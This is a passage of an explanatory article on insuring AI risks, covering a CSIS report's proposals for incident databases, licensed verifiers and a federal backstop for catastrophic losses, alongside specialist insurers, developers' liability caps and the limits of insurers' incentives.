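A chart in the same report compares 14 AI risks with eight kinds of policy, and CSIS counts 90 of the 112 combinations, or 80 percent, as excluded. That percentage is a misleading measure of the gap in cover, because nobody expects employment insurance to pay for a patent dispute. If exactly one kind of policy fully covered each risk, 98 of the 112 combinations would still lack cover. The chart also draws on an Aon analysis from 2023, so it doesn't measure the effect of the new exclusions.

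### What specialist insurers offer

A small market has formed for explicit AI cover. Since 2018, Munich Re has sold a policy that pays if an AI system's accuracy falls below an agreed level. Armilla covers up to $25 million per customer in losses from inaccurate output, and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC) covers up to $50 million.

These limits are small for a large bank, but they protect the insurer from correlated losses. An insurer with 100 customers at the $50 million limit would owe $5 billion if one defect led all of them to claim the full amount. Some policies also exclude the companies that know least about their AI. An addition to AXA XL's cyber insurance covers businesses that develop or run their own generative models but not those that use a service such as ChatGPT.

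Developers' contracts leave much of the remaining risk with their customers. OpenAI's standard terms limit its liability to what the customer paid in the previous 12 months. If a software company paid $200,000 for a model and a defect cost it $5 million, it could recover at most 4 percent of its loss, unless an exception applied, such as the one for copyright claims. OpenAI reportedly has insurance of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks. Divided equally among 10,000 injured businesses, that would be $30,000 each.

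The insurance scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey think people worry too much about AI's insurability. They note that insurers already pay some AI claims under ordinary policies, and they expect a specialized market to develop, as one did for cyberattacks over about 20 years. CSIS doubts that AI will follow the same path, because it thinks a cyber breach at one company doesn't automatically spread to others with the same software. But it also cites the CrowdStrike outage of 2024, in which a faulty update to security software disrupted many organizations at once. Cyber insurers therefore already face some correlated losses and still sell cover.

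### Better records and independent inspectors

CSIS's first proposal is a national database of AI incidents, modeled on the aviation system in which pilots and air traffic controllers report near misses. That system's operators remove identifying details, and people who file reports get some protection from penalties. Companies would report ordinary AI failures voluntarily, while a law would require reports of severe failures in health care and critical infrastructure.

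The database would help insurers estimate how often ordinary failures happen, but only if it also recorded how many organizations used each kind of system. Fifty failures among 1,000 hospitals would be five times the rate of fifty among 5,000. The newspaper counts of elevator deaths couldn't be turned into rates because nobody knew how many elevators each kind of building had. Even a good database might contain no example of the rare failure that affects everyone at once.

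Independent verifiers would give insurers information they lack about their customers. A state would license expert bodies to check AI systems against measurable standards, and a company whose systems passed would gain some advantage in court. Connecticut has authorized a voluntary pilot with up to five verifiers, starting in July 2027. AIUC already requires its customers to meet a standard of its own, with outside evaluations every three months.

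The nonprofit Fathom developed this idea and paid for the CSIS study. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil objects that developers who choose and pay their own verifiers will look for lenient ones, as banks did with credit rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. CSIS replies that verifiers would need a public license, and that bills in Connecticut and Ohio would bar their staff from owning shares in the companies they check. UL's history partly supports both sides. Manufacturers paid for its tests, but insurers had their own money at risk and could ignore a label they didn't trust.

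UL's commercial successor, UL Solutions, now certifies AI products too. According to UL Solutions (2025), its UL 3115 framework covers areas such as reliability, privacy, security and fairness, and products that meet it may carry the UL mark. UL Solutions (2026) announced in March that the first two certificates had gone to an energy management system and a platform for running smart buildings.

The AI certificate rests on much less evidence than the old label did. In UL Solutions' *Building Trust in AI* (2026), the company's chief scientist, Robert Slone, explains that its assessors only review documents that the customer submits. Merrill's engineers heated, dropped and blew up products to find out how they failed. Slone adds that a certificate applies only to one version of a product and one use, and doesn't mean that the product is free of risk. An insurer could use the certificate to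 learn how a company manages its AI, but would still need tests of what the system does.

### A government backstop for the largest losses

No inspection regime will catch every shared defect, so CSIS also proposes that the federal government prepare to pay for the largest losses. The government has done this before. Private insurers wouldn't cover nuclear power stations on their own, and in 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which limited what they could owe. In 2002, the government began sharing the cost of terrorist attacks.

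CSIS prefers the nuclear model because it makes the industry pay first. A July 2026 report by AIUC, Aon and others suggests about $500 million of private cover, followed by an industry fund in the low tens of billions. With a fund of $20 billion, chosen here for illustration, the cost would fall as follows:

| Total loss | Private cover | Industry fund | Government |
|---|---|---|---|
| $300 million | $300 million | $0 | $0 |
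| $10 billion | $500 million | $9.5 billion | $0 |
| $30 billion | $500 million | $20 billion | $9.5 billion |

The fund gives developers a reason to care about one another's safety, since all of them would pay for one company's disaster. But if the government pays for the largest losses, developers have less reason to prevent them. It would also be hard to decide when the backstop applied. A nuclear accident happens at a known power station, while an AI failure might appear as thousands of small losses in different industries, and lawyers could argue for years about whether they had one cause. After a cyberattack in 2017, the drug company Merck and its insurers fought until 2024 over whether an exclusion for acts of war applied to a claim of about $1.4 billion.

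CSIS says a backstop would cost nothing if no catastrophe occurred. It would pay nothing in that case, but developers might still take more risks because they expected help. CSIS would therefore wait for better loss data before putting the backstop into effect.

### Harms that insurers have no reason to prevent

An insurer watches its loss ratio, the share of its premiums that it pays out in claims. If it collects $100 million and pays $60 million, the ratio is 60 percent. If harm doubles and the insurer doubles its premiums, the ratio is still 60 percent, but it has $80 million left for its costs and profit instead of $40 million. An insurer therefore has much less reason to reduce losses it can charge for than to prevent losses it didn't expect. The fire insurers who raised premiums to pay for burned cities behaved this way.

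Insurers may also reduce the losses they cover while making others worse. UL's authorized history acknowledges that UL and other fire experts helped make asbestos popular in homes and schools. Asbestos did slow fires, as the insurers wanted, but people later died from breathing its fibers, and fire insurers didn't have to pay for those deaths.

In a 2025 study discussed by CSIS, Daniel Schwarcz and Josephine Wolff found that cyber insurers competed on price and breadth of cover while asking little about their customers' security. The insurers also routinely reimbursed ransom payments, which may have helped pay for further attacks. CSIS takes this as a reason to build databases and verification before the AI market grows. Better information would make it easier for insurers to demand safety, but competition could still discourage them from doing so.

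The law can give insurers a reason to prevent a harm by making someone other than the victim pay for it, as workers' compensation did for accidents on factory elevators. Many harms from AI still fall only on the victim. If a wrongly rejected job applicant never makes a claim, an insurer has no financial reason to look for the mistake.
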